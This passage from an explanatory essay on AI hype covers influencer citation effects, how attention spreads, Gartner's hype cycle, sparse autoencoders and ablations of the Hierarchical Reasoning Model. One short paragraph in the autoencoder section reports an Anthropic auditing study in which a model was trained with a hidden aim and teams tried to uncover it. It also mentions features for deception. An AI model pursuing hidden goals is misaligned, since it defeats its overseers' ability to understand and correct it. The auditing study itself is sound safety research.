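The two influencers may have caused the extra citations, or they may be good at spotting papers that would have done well anyway. To see how much this selection could explain, suppose 100 papers look alike on every measure used for matching, but 20 of them come with an impressive demonstration. Those 20 get 30 citations each and the other 80 get 10 each, whether or not anyone posts about them.

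In a hypothetical set of 100 papers, 20 include demonstrations. An influencer who likes demonstrations shares 15 of those 20 papers and 5 of the other 80. The shared papers average 25 citations and the rest about 11, even though the posts added no citations.

Weissburg and colleagues tried to correct for this problem with review scores. A post should not affect what reviewers think of a paper, so if shared papers got better reviews than their matches, the difference would reflect selection, and they could subtract it. In the 939 pairs with available scores, the reviews were about equally good.

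Before the correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half of papers and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. After the correction, the estimates were smaller but all still above zero.

The correction works only if whatever attracts influencers affects reviewers similarly. The results on abstracts give a reason to doubt this, because rhetorical strength was associated with more citations but not with review scores. If influencers prefer boldly written papers, comparing reviews would not reveal that preference. Weissburg and colleagues list novelty and hype among the factors they could not measure.

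A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides which papers get a post. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial with 11 life-science journals. Eleven researchers, who had an average of about 15,000 followers at the start, each tweeted about articles from one journal. For each post, a coordinator randomly picked five recent articles from the journal. The researcher tweeted about one, and the other four served as controls. The trial included 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

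In the five journals with download data, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the next day. After that, the difference was no longer consistent. The tweets also led to more tweets, and three years later the tweeted papers had 24 on average, while the controls had about 12.

After three years, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Branch and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect a true gain of 12%, and at least 770 to detect one of 7%, so the trial can't distinguish a small benefit from none. But a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the average gain is unlikely to be much more than a third, well below the differences for the AI influencers.

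Other trials had mostly similar results. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, a journal posted once about each of 89 papers and did not post about 88 others. Two years later, the promoted papers had slightly fewer citations on average, but the difference was well within chance. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* describes a trial of 162 papers in which promotion raised an online attention score but had no clear effect on citations.

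Larger campaigns may have a larger effect. Branch and colleagues review one in which a medical journal promoted 24 papers with press releases, graphics, social media and news coverage. After two years, the promoted papers had 17% to 19% more citations than 24 control papers, according to two databases. In a third database, the difference was 11% and not statistically significant.

The life-science results still can't be applied directly to AI. Branch and colleagues note that accounts with more than 10,000 followers typically have as many followers from the general public, who don't write papers, as from science. An account that specialises in new AI preprints probably reaches more people who could cite them. AI researchers also publish faster and rely more on X, and the two influencers had far larger audiences than the accounts in earlier studies.

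On present evidence, influencers probably cause some extra citations in AI, but the ratios of 1.7 and 2.6 are better read as upper estimates of a post's effect.

### How one mention becomes ten

The tweets in the life-science trial set off further tweets, and those may have set off more. Physicists and mathematicians describe this with a branching model. Suppose each mention of a paper causes n further mentions on average, where n is below 1. One mention from outside, such as a newspaper article, leads to n mentions in the next round, n × n in the round after that, and so on:

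total mentions = 1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − n)

The total is 5 when n = 0.8 and 10 when n = 0.9, so a small difference in how readily people pass something on can double the attention it gets. If ten times as many people discuss one model as another, that doesn't mean it is ten times better, or even that people found it ten times more interesting.

The formula follows from *Endogenous Versus Exogenous Shocks in Complex Networks*, a study of Amazon book sales by Sornette, Deschâtres and colleagues. After the New York Times recommended *Strong Women Stay Young* on 4 June 2002, the book rose from a rank in the 2,000s to sixth in under 12 hours, then sales declined. A novel by Nora Roberts peaked that same month without any such article. Its sales rose and fell slowly, over about four months in all.

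Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, applied the model to daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos. They wrote the rate of views at time t as

rate(t) = outside views(t) + sum over earlier viewers of (people influenced × chance that they act now)

The last term matters because some people watch a video within minutes of hearing about it and others after weeks. The delays follow a power law, so long waits are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

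About 90% of the videos had little activity or only random ups and downs. The other 10% had bursts, which Crane and Sornette sorted by the share of views that fell on the busiest day. The last column of the table is calculated from the most common rate of decline in each group.

| Kind of burst | Growth before the peak | Share of all views on the peak day | Views ten days after the peak, relative to one day after |
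|---|---|---|---|
| Outside push, little passing on | Very little | 80–100% | 4% |
| Outside push, much passing on | Very little | 20–80% | 25% |
| Word of mouth | Substantial | Up to 20% | 63% |

A sudden jump in attention points to an outside cause, such as a front-page story or a post by a famous person. The speed of the decline shows whether the audience kept passing the news on. Crane and Sornette call the videos in the three groups "junk", "quality" and "viral", but the label "quality" is misleading for factual claims, because people can pass on a false claim about a new model for weeks.

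The model makes the strong assumption that n is the same in every round. In practice, people run out of friends who haven't heard the news, and a bigger story can displace it. If n reached 1, the formula would predict endless growth, which is impossible with a finite audience. Some people in the model can influence many more others than average, as long as the average stays the same.

The three kinds of burst are also harder to tell apart in practice than the table suggests. *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions* (2009) notes that the groups' rates of decline overlap, so Crane and Sornette had to sort the videos by a separate method first. That casts doubt on their description of the groups as robust. Sornette and colleagues likewise kept only the 138 of about 1,000 peaks in book sales whose decline closely fitted a power law. Neither data set covers AI papers, so neither supports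 an estimate of n for AI news.

The formula also counts accurate and inaccurate mentions alike, which matters for misattribution. Suppose a careful first post says that Larch 2, the imaginary model from earlier, scored 78% "with a calculator and eight attempts". When people pass on a mention that includes this qualification, 80% of the new mentions keep it, and nobody restores it once it is gone. The number of mentions that include it is then 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8n).

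If n is 0.5, there are 2 mentions in total, and about 1.7 of them include the qualification. If n is 0.9, there are 10 mentions, and only about 3.6 include it. Most people would then see the claim without the qualification, even though the first post was accurate and most people who passed it on were careful. The 80% is invented, but for any figure below 100%, the share of mentions that keep the qualification falls as the news spreads further.

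### Press releases and the news

Journalists often get the blame for exaggerated science stories. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, checked where the exaggeration began. According to an accompanying editorial, *Preventing bad reporting on health research*, they identified all 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in one year, then traced the original papers and 668 related news stories.

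The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration, which Rhodes (2015) lists: advice to readers to change their behaviour, claims of cause and effect based only on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond what the paper said. Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the universities' press releases.

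2 Minute Medicine (2014), a medical news site, reports that the odds of an exaggerated news story were 6.5 times higher when the press release exaggerated. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the stories based on restrained releases exaggerated, about 62% of those based on exaggerated releases would. The exaggerated releases did not get significantly more news coverage, so the universities that issued them seem to have gained little from exaggerating.

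Sumner and colleagues' study of press releases was observational, so the odds ratio may overstate how much a more careful release would change the news. Some topics may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. The researchers also counted a claim as exaggerated only if it went beyond the paper, so they would not have counted a press release that faithfully repeated an overstatement in the paper itself.

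This evidence comes from health research, and AI news may work differently. AI companies announce many of their models directly to the public, so a journalist's source can be the company's marketing department. But at least one known AI case follows the pattern. The American Marketing Association's headline about AI literacy overstated a study in the association's own journal.

### When the news reaches the stock market

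Investors sometimes react to a single component. On 24 March 2026, Google Research published TurboQuant, an algorithm that greatly reduces the working memory AI models need while running. Quartz reported that memory manufacturers' shares fell that week. Samsung lost nearly 5%, SK Hynix 6% and Kioxia almost 6%, and the American companies Micron and Sandisk also fell.

Investors apparently reasoned, much as they did when Nvidia's shares fell after DeepSeek-R1, that manufacturers will sell less hardware if each model needs less of it. But memory chips also store a model's weights, not just its working memory. Companies may also spend the savings on better models, as Amodei argued in Nvidia's case. Analysts told Quartz that the long-term outlook for chip demand had not changed.

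By 7 July, Micron's shares had risen nearly 230% since the start of the year, according to Axios' *Chip stocks plunge despite strong report from Samsung* (2026). Investors' fears in March did not keep the price down for long. The rise doesn't prove that the algorithm was unimportant, because demand for memory might have grown even faster without it.

It is also unclear how much TurboQuant contributed to the fall in March. On the day of the Axios story, Intel fell 9.7% and a broad fund of chip companies fell more than 5%, just after Samsung reported strong results. Analysts blamed worries about AI spending and high share prices rather than a new algorithm. Chip shares can evidently lose 5% in a day without a technical breakthrough, so a headline that blames a fall on the latest AI paper may be wrong.

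## Whether attention follows the hype cycle curve

The evidence suggests that most technologies don't follow the hype cycle, the curve of rising, falling and partly recovering expectations that Gartner introduced in 1995. People in the industry often cite the curve to predict a comeback when attention to a technology fades. If most technologies did follow it, a slump in enthusiasm for AI would be a normal stage on the way to wide use.

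### How Gartner draws the curve

The table combines the five phases in Gartner's 2026 Hype Cycle for agentic AI with the adoption figures from *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), which explained the method to the company's clients.

| Phase | What happens | Adoption among likely users |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Trigger | A breakthrough or product launch gets people talking | Usually only prototypes exist |
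| Peak of Inflated Expectations | Use grows, but there is more hype than proof | Almost none |
| Trough of Disillusionment | Early users report poor performance and low returns | Under 5% |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Some users see benefits and others learn from them | Rises to about 30% |
| Plateau of Productivity | The technology goes mainstream | About 30% and upwards |

The horizontal axis of the hype cycle showed maturity in 2003, and Gartner now describes it as proven value over time. The vertical axis showed "visibility" in 2003 and now shows expectations. Visibility can be high while expectations are low, as when a technology is in the news every day because people have stopped believing in it.

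Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. According to Linden and Fenn, the analysts rely mostly on the level of hype during the early phases, when little else is known, and more on maturity, performance and adoption later. The company says it draws on research, surveys and conversations with suppliers and clients.

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. TechRepublic reported that generative AI was entering the Trough of Disillusionment that year, although Gartner expected spending on it to grow by 76%. In January 2026, Gartner (2026) said AI would be in the Trough throughout 2026 and forecast a 44% rise in AI spending, to $2.52 trillion.

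Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* still placed agents at the Peak. Only 17% of the organisations surveyed had deployed them, but more than 60% expected to within two years. None of the 30 technologies on Gartner's separate 2026 curve for generative AI had reached the Plateau, Hwang reported for Digital Today, and applications such as coding assistants were on the Slope.

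Hwang adds that more than half of the target market had already adopted these applications. Under Gartner's 2003 rule, the Plateau starts at about 30% adoption, so the applications should have been on it. Gartner may have changed the rule, but readers can't tell from the dot on the curve alone.

### Two curves in one

The odd shape makes more sense as the sum of two simpler curves. Linden and Fenn attribute the first part to "vacuous hype", mainly in the media, and the second to better performance and growing adoption. Early enthusiasm rises and falls like a bell. Maturity follows an S-curve, which climbs slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

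attention = early enthusiasm + interest due to real use

The table shows three imaginary technologies. Any early enthusiasm peaks at 100 points in year 2. Any real use eventually adds 60 points, half of them by year 6.

| Technology | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm, then real use | 14 | 101 | 17 | 53 |
| Enthusiasm only | 14 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Real use only | 0 | 1 | 16 | 53 |

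Only the first row looks like Gartner's curve. In year 2, an observer could not tell it from the second row, because the S-curve that separates them has barely begun, so early excitement is little help in predicting whether a recovery will follow. The sum also requires a common unit for media enthusiasm and practical use, and Gartner has none.

### What happened when people checked

In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), the sociologist Arie Rip describes folk theories as generalisations that grow out of people's working practices, serve their purposes and guide what they do next. Bareis cites Rip in calling Gartner's curve a folk theory, and adds that the curve lacks any empirical basis. This goes a little further than Rip's own definition, quoted in the blog post *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006), which says a folk theory is "based in some experience, but not necessarily systematically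 checked." Plenty of people have seen a technology boom, crash and return, but they had no count of how often it happens.

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of them (tidal power, solar cells and a way of turning coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's placements on the curve with counts of news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and asked Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. This was a small test in one industry, but Gartner could make the same comparison for every technology it plots.

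Steinert returned to the question with Dedehayir and a larger set of data. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies with the company's reports. They still thought that peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily with Gartner's model. In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), van Lente and colleagues compared case studies of internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot".

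In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of Gartner's hype cycle charts. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well". According to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), many technologies died, and nobody noticed some major ones even as they became mainstream. The critic David Gerard points out that smartphones appeared on the Slope in 2006 without ever having been at the Peak.

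The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work and gives the clearest numbers. Perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation to excitement to despondency to wide adoption. Of those that fell into the Trough, six in ten did not rise again. If both estimates cover the same technologies, and those that rose again became widely used, only about half of the technologies entered the Trough. Cloud computing, for example, grew more or less steadily, without euphoria or a bust.

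These estimates are rough because the magazine relied largely on Gartner's placements, which are themselves in doubt, and because a technology can leave the chart for several reasons. In the talk *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, Gartner says that some technologies never come out of the Trough, while others become obsolete or merge into something else. A technology that changed its name may also look like a failure. But the count would have to be badly wrong for the full cycle to be normal.

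A low average also doesn't determine what happens in any single case. The Economist used its findings to cast doubt on AI's prospects when only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services. Two years later, according to Hwang, generative AI applications had spread through more than half of their market.

### Why the curve seems right anyway

People looking for examples of the hype cycle usually start with technologies that succeeded. Britain's railway bubble burst in the 19th century, and companies used the money they had raised to build the network. The internet had its crash in 2000. Carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers also had a boom, but few people cite them as examples of the cycle because no recovery followed.

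This is survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose 100 technologies fall into the Trough and 40 recover. Someone who looks back only at the technologies in use today finds those 40 and misses the other 60, so the recovery rate appears to be 100% instead of 40%.

The curve is also hard to refute, because almost anything that happens can be labelled afterwards as one of its named exceptions. Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, but that "fast-track" technologies skip both. "Phoenix" technologies, which in their view included AI, repeat the cycle, "ghost" technologies stay in the Trough for a long time, and others become "extinct".

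Each technology also has its own vertical scale. Linden and Fenn explain that a specialised wireless network may get less attention at its peak than a consumer product gets at any time, so no particular number of articles or searches counts as a peak. The time scale also varies. Linden and Fenn's "normal" technologies took five to eight years and "long-fuse" ones up to two decades, while Gartner now says three to five years is common.

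A testable version of the hype cycle would state in advance how far attention will fall and recover, and by when. An analyst might predict that the number of news stories about AI agents will fall by at least half by the end of 2027 and regain half of that loss by 2030. This prediction would be much easier to disprove than a dot labelled "Peak" on the curve.

Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez tried something similar for generative AI in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*. They tracked venture capital, new companies, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. According to Esade's summary in *Has the AI hype peaked?*, media attention fluctuated but grew overall instead of sliding into the Trough. Website traffic dipped in 2023, and the researchers suspected university holidays were the cause.

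Their result counts against a general loss of interest, but it doesn't show that users were satisfied. A company can be disappointed with its first project and still spend more on the next one. Gartner can therefore keep generative AI in the Trough while spending rises sharply, provided the axis measures expectations. If it measured visibility, as it did in 2003, the placement would be much harder to defend. The researchers call their work exploratory and suggest that products offered free to individuals may skip some of the phases.

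### The curve as a warning to buyers

Gartner can reply that its clients need advice more than they need a curve that every technology follows. Linden and Fenn's central lesson was that a company should not invest in a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignore it just because it has disappointed people. That advice would be good even if only a fifth of technologies completed the cycle. Gartner has also given specific warnings about technologies that people are excited about. For example, Gartner (2026) predicted in October that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls.

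The first half of the curve also has more support than the second. People do often expect too much of a new technology before they have used it. The upward line after the Trough is dangerous because anyone with a failing project can take it to mean that recovery comes next. By The Economist's estimate, that assumption would be wrong more often than right.

### When promises change what people build

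Gartner's curve suggests that a technology matures separately from the rise and fall of opinion about it. Researchers in the sociology of expectations argue that promises about the future attract money and people, and so influence which technologies get built. Bareis calls hype "performative" in this sense because it attracts investors, raises share prices and creates new companies.

During the dotcom boom of the 1990s, investors expected too much of online shopping, and 135 large internet companies failed when the market crashed. Before the crash, telecoms firms had spent billions on fibre-optic cables, which later carried the modern internet. Investment made during the hype therefore funded some of the recovery. A technology that attracted less money might have worked equally well but never had the chance to recover.

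Belief in the hype cycle can also affect what happens to a technology. Steinert and Leifer describe it as a strong influence on large companies' investment decisions. Executives who think a slump is temporary may keep paying engineers who then solve the problem, while those who think a peak is about to pass may hold back investment and help cause the slump.

This account explains how hype can have real consequences, but it is difficult to test. Good technical results also attract money, so when progress follows an investment boom, it is hard to tell which caused the other. The account also gives no fixed sequence of phases. Van Lente and colleagues found that expectations at different levels affect how well a field copes with disappointment. For instance, researchers might lose faith in one product but still believe in the field's broader aim and move to another method.

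### Sparse autoencoders and the bridge

Researchers' hopes for sparse autoencoders rose and fell within about a year. These components are tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The usual view has been that a single neuron, one of the small units in a network, often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps legal language and pictures of dogs, which would make it confusing to read neurons one at a time.

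The autoencoders in the DeepSeek-OCR debate squeezed text into fewer numbers. A sparse autoencoder instead spreads the model's activity at one point over a much longer list of numbers, called features, and keeps nearly all of them at zero. In simplified form, engineers train it to minimise

loss = (error in rebuilding the original activity)² + λ × (sum of all feature values)

The first term makes the features keep the information. The second penalises every active feature, so a larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful explanation. Researchers don't specify the autoencoder's concepts in advance. They work out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it.

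In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and an average of fewer than 300 were active per token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to flattery, deception and errors in code.

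The method had visible limits from the beginning. The features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity at that point, which left much unexplained, and about two-thirds of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in the researchers' sample. A month later, OpenAI reported that when it replaced part of GPT-4's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed only as well as one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power.

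Most people first encountered the research through Golden Gate Claude, a comic demonstration that Anthropic opened to the public for 24 hours. It was a version of the model with its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up very high. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The demonstration was honest and made an important point, because changing the feature did change the model's behaviour.

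The demonstration was fun because the chatbot brought every conversation back to the bridge, though a written instruction to do so could have produced something similar. Researchers valued it because the autoencoder had found the concept without being told to look for it, and because the same method might reveal deception. A visitor who concluded that engineers could now adjust a model's mind precisely was reading too much into the demonstration.

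### Simpler methods did better

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published *AxBench*, which compared ways of steering a model towards a chosen concept, much as Anthropic had done with the Golden Gate Bridge. They tested two of Google's open Gemma models and scored the answers for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9, while sparse autoencoders averaged under 0.2.

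The autoencoders also did worse than other methods at detecting concepts. One of the best methods was very simple. It subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. But that method learned from labelled examples, while the autoencoders were trained without any.

Steering also depends on which features are chosen. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov showed later in 2025 that a feature that responds to a concept in the input does not always affect the output. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold. *AxBench* was therefore strong evidence against the usual way of steering with autoencoders, but weaker evidence against the autoencoders' features.

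Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from its own work on autoencoders in March 2025. The team wanted to detect harmful requests, including disguised ones unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activity fitted to labelled examples, did this almost perfectly. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team gave this line of research a lower priority, though it still found autoencoders useful for spotting problems in a dataset.

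Both tests were for concepts that the researchers could already name. If someone knows what to look for and has examples, a simpler tool will usually do. "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts" (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction.

In a March 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data and question the model, so their success was only partly due to the autoencoders. The fourth team, which failed, had no access to the model's internals or its training data.

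More recent work questions the reason for using them. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

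If this holds for other models, researchers may often be able to avoid using the extra network and losing information through it. But a concept can still be spread over many neurons, so understanding each neuron separately would not necessarily reveal the concept.

These events fit Gartner's curve easily, with a peak in May 2024, a trough in March 2025 and a gentle slope of specialised uses afterwards, but the fit depends on which events are chosen and isn't based on any count of articles, users or researchers. The peak was public enthusiasm for a chatbot that was online for a day, while the trough was disappointment among specialists who had tested the method on practical tasks. Gartner's scheme can also accommodate the return to neurons as a second trough, as "extinction" by a competing method, or as a sign that the tool had helped researchers towards a better one.

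The sociology of expectations fits one part of the story better. Google DeepMind's team may well have judged autoencoders correctly when it gave them a lower priority, but it also moved skilled people to other work, which made further improvements less likely.

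## Finding which component produced the gain: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small AI model for solving puzzles, became famous in the summer of 2025 for its brain-inspired design. By August, outside researchers had replaced its parts one at a time and found that most of its success came from a part that had received much less attention. Other researchers have since kept testing HRM and its successors, so it is now one of the best-documented cases in AI of crediting the wrong component for a model's success.

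### How the model works

HRM comes from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each ARC task has two or three pairs of coloured grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid.

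HRM doesn't write a chain of thought. It fills in the whole answer grid at once and then revises it. For ARC tasks, the process has five steps:

1. Software makes up to 1,000 variants of each task by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. Engineers call this data augmentation.
2. Every variant gets a puzzle identifier, which stands for a vector that the model learns in training. The model receives one input grid and its identifier, without the example pairs. It has already trained on those pairs, so the identifier has to tell it which rule to apply.
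3. A fast module updates its internal state twice, and then a slow module updates its own state once. This cycle runs twice. Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as a planner and the fast one as handling detailed computation.
4. The model produces an answer and a halting signal, which estimates whether it should stop or continue. If it continues, an outer refinement loop feeds the internal states back in for another round, up to 16 in all. In training, the software corrects the weights after every round.
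5. Software undoes the rotations and recolourings and counts the answers. The two most common become the two attempts.

In simplified form, the two modules in step 3 do this:

fast state ← fast module(fast state, slow state, puzzle)

slow state ← slow module(slow state, fast state)

Wang and colleagues reported that HRM, with 27 million weights and no pre-training on text, solved 40.3% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, solved 34.5%. People usually quoted HRM's score as 41%. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that posts on X about the paper drew more than 4 million views and YouTube videos about it drew over 475,000. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) adds that the code received 10,000 stars on GitHub within two months.

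The paper's summary is easy to misread. It mentions "only 1000 training samples" and then "nearly perfect performance" on complex Sudoku puzzles. With 1,000 training puzzles, HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles. The nearly perfect results came from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

The paper also gave little evidence that the hierarchy of fast and slow modules was responsible for the ARC score. Wang and colleagues found that HRM scored about twice as high as an ordinary transformer of the same size. But they had added the hierarchy and the halting loop together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. They also found that the slow module's activity was more varied than the fast module's, by a ratio similar to one measured between areas of the mouse brain, but acknowledged that this evidence was only correlational.

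### What happened when ARC Prize replaced the parts

In August 2025, ARC Prize ran HRM on tasks that are not available online. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on 120 tasks from the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first result impressive for such a small model but said the second did not show meaningful progress.

The organisation then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the score on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

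| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow one refinement in training instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight rounds in training instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the 400 evaluation tasks, without 560 other tasks | 31%, down from 41% |
| Make 300 variants of each task instead of 1,000 | Nearly the full score |
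| Make 30 variants of each task | Within 4% of the best score |

The hierarchy, which gave the model its name and most of its publicity, therefore contributed little to the gain. The outer loop contributed much more, although it got less attention in the paper.

ARC Prize found that the refinement loop helped more during training than at test time, when extra rounds give the model longer to work on each puzzle. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both had only one round at test time.

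The 31% result shows that HRM got most of its score from training on the tasks it would be tested on, and relatively little from general skill learned on other puzzles. It didn't see the answers during training, because it trained only on the example pairs and ARC Prize scored it on the separate test grids. It also can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier was not in its training data, so anyone who wanted to use it on a new puzzle would have to train it again.

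Much of the original claim held up. ARC Prize roughly reproduced the public score and found no sign of serious overfitting, which might have cut the score on the hidden tasks to 10% or less. The refinement loop also made a large difference. A sceptic who dismissed the model after hearing that "the hierarchy did nothing" would have missed a small, cheap system that could solve about a third of the hidden tasks.

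### Equal weights do not mean equal computing

ARC Prize gave its transformer the same number of weights as HRM, but HRM used more computation. The extra computation, rather than the hierarchy, might explain part of the remaining gap of about 5 points. ARC Prize also did not tune the transformer's settings, which put it at a further disadvantage.

Ge and colleagues removed HRM's slow module and gave the fast one eight layers, which kept the total number of layers the same. The simpler model was as accurate as HRM or slightly better, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes on the same kind of chip. This is stronger evidence than ARC Prize's result that the hierarchy didn't produce HRM's gain, because extra computing can't explain why the simpler model did as well.

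HRM, described as a 27-million-parameter model, has 476 million parameters when its table of puzzle identifiers is included. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 27.3 million figure leaves out this table, which holds another 448.7 million numbers. Each identifier is a row of 512 numbers, so the table has room for about 876,000 task variants. The model uses only one row at a time, so the table adds little computation. But training adjusts those numbers too, and they store what the model has learned about each puzzle.

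Neri and colleagues also tried adding a third internal state to HRM without adding any weights. Their version ran the lower module 24 times per round, compared with 4 in the original, so it would have been unclear whether any improvement came from the new state or the extra computation. They found no improvement, because they could do only short training runs and none of their models solved more than a handful of tasks.

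### Dividing the credit between two components

An ablation measures what a component adds to one particular version of a system. In another version, the same component may add more or less. Suppose engineers test a model with and without two components, A and B:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| A alone | 25 |
| B alone | 35 |
| Both | 50 |

Adding A first raises the score from 20 to 25, a gain of 5 points. Adding it after B raises the score from 35 to 50, a gain of 15. Both numbers are correct, so a company promoting A could quote 15 and a critic could quote 5.

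The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared payoff, averages a component's gain over every possible order:

credit for A = ½ × (25 − 20) + ½ × (50 − 35) = 10

credit for B = ½ × (35 − 20) + ½ × (50 − 25) = 20

The two credits add up to 30, the whole improvement from 20 to 50. A alone adds 5 points and B alone adds 15, so the score with both would have been 40 if they had worked independently. The other 10 points come from an interaction, meaning that each component works better when the other is present. The Shapley value splits those points equally between them. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't mean A would add 10 points in any real product.

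ARC Prize's results allow a rough version of this calculation for HRM. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) summarises them as 19% for HRM without refinement, 39% with it, and 35.7% for the ordinary transformer with refinement. ARC Prize found the two designs about equal without refinement, so the transformer would also score about 19%. On these figures, the hierarchy adds nothing without refinement and 3.3 points with it, while refinement adds 16.7 points to the transformer and 20 to HRM. Averaging each component's two gains gives Shapley credits of just under 2 points for the hierarchy and just over 18 for refinement.

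Few developers can test every combination of components in a whole system. Testing two components takes four versions of the model, but testing ten takes 1,024, and each version may take days to train. Most papers therefore start from the finished system and remove one component at a time, which shows only what each component adds when all the others are already present.

Components can also make one another redundant. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tests refinement in a different kind of system for the same puzzles. Removing refinement lowered the score by only 0.75 points, to 56.75%. The plausible range for this change ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of a quarter of a point, so the true effect may be zero. The paper attributes the small drop to the system already choosing well among several candidate answers, which left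 few mistakes for refinement to fix.

That result limits the findings on HRM without contradicting them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report on its annual competition, calls the refinement loop the "central theme" of the year's progress. The term covers many methods that repeatedly improve a program or a model using feedback, and a loop that doubles one system's score may have almost no effect on another's.

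### A smaller model with a longer list of ablations

Two months after ARC Prize's tests, Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network of about 7 million weights, again not counting the identifier table. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM.

TRM keeps two internal states, but its paper describes them more plainly. One holds the current answer, and the other holds working notes that help to improve it. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that we can explain why both are useful without a theory of the brain. The model would have no record of how it reached its answer without the notes, and if the answer had no state of its own, the model would have to store it among them.

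Jolicoeur-Martineau criticised the HRM paper for having no ablation table, and published one for TRM. Each row below shows TRM with one part changed back to something close to HRM's design. The scores are for difficult Sudoku puzzles, on which HRM scored 55.0%.

| Version of TRM | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% | – |
| HRM's method of learning when to halt | 86.1% | 1.3 |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4% | 5.0 |
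| No averaging of the weights during training | 79.9% | 7.5 |
| Four layers instead of two | 79.5% | 7.9 |
| Attention instead of a simpler way of combining cells | 74.7% | 12.7 |
| Fewer updates per round | 73.7% | 13.7 |
| HRM's shortcut for working out corrections | 56.5% | 30.9 |

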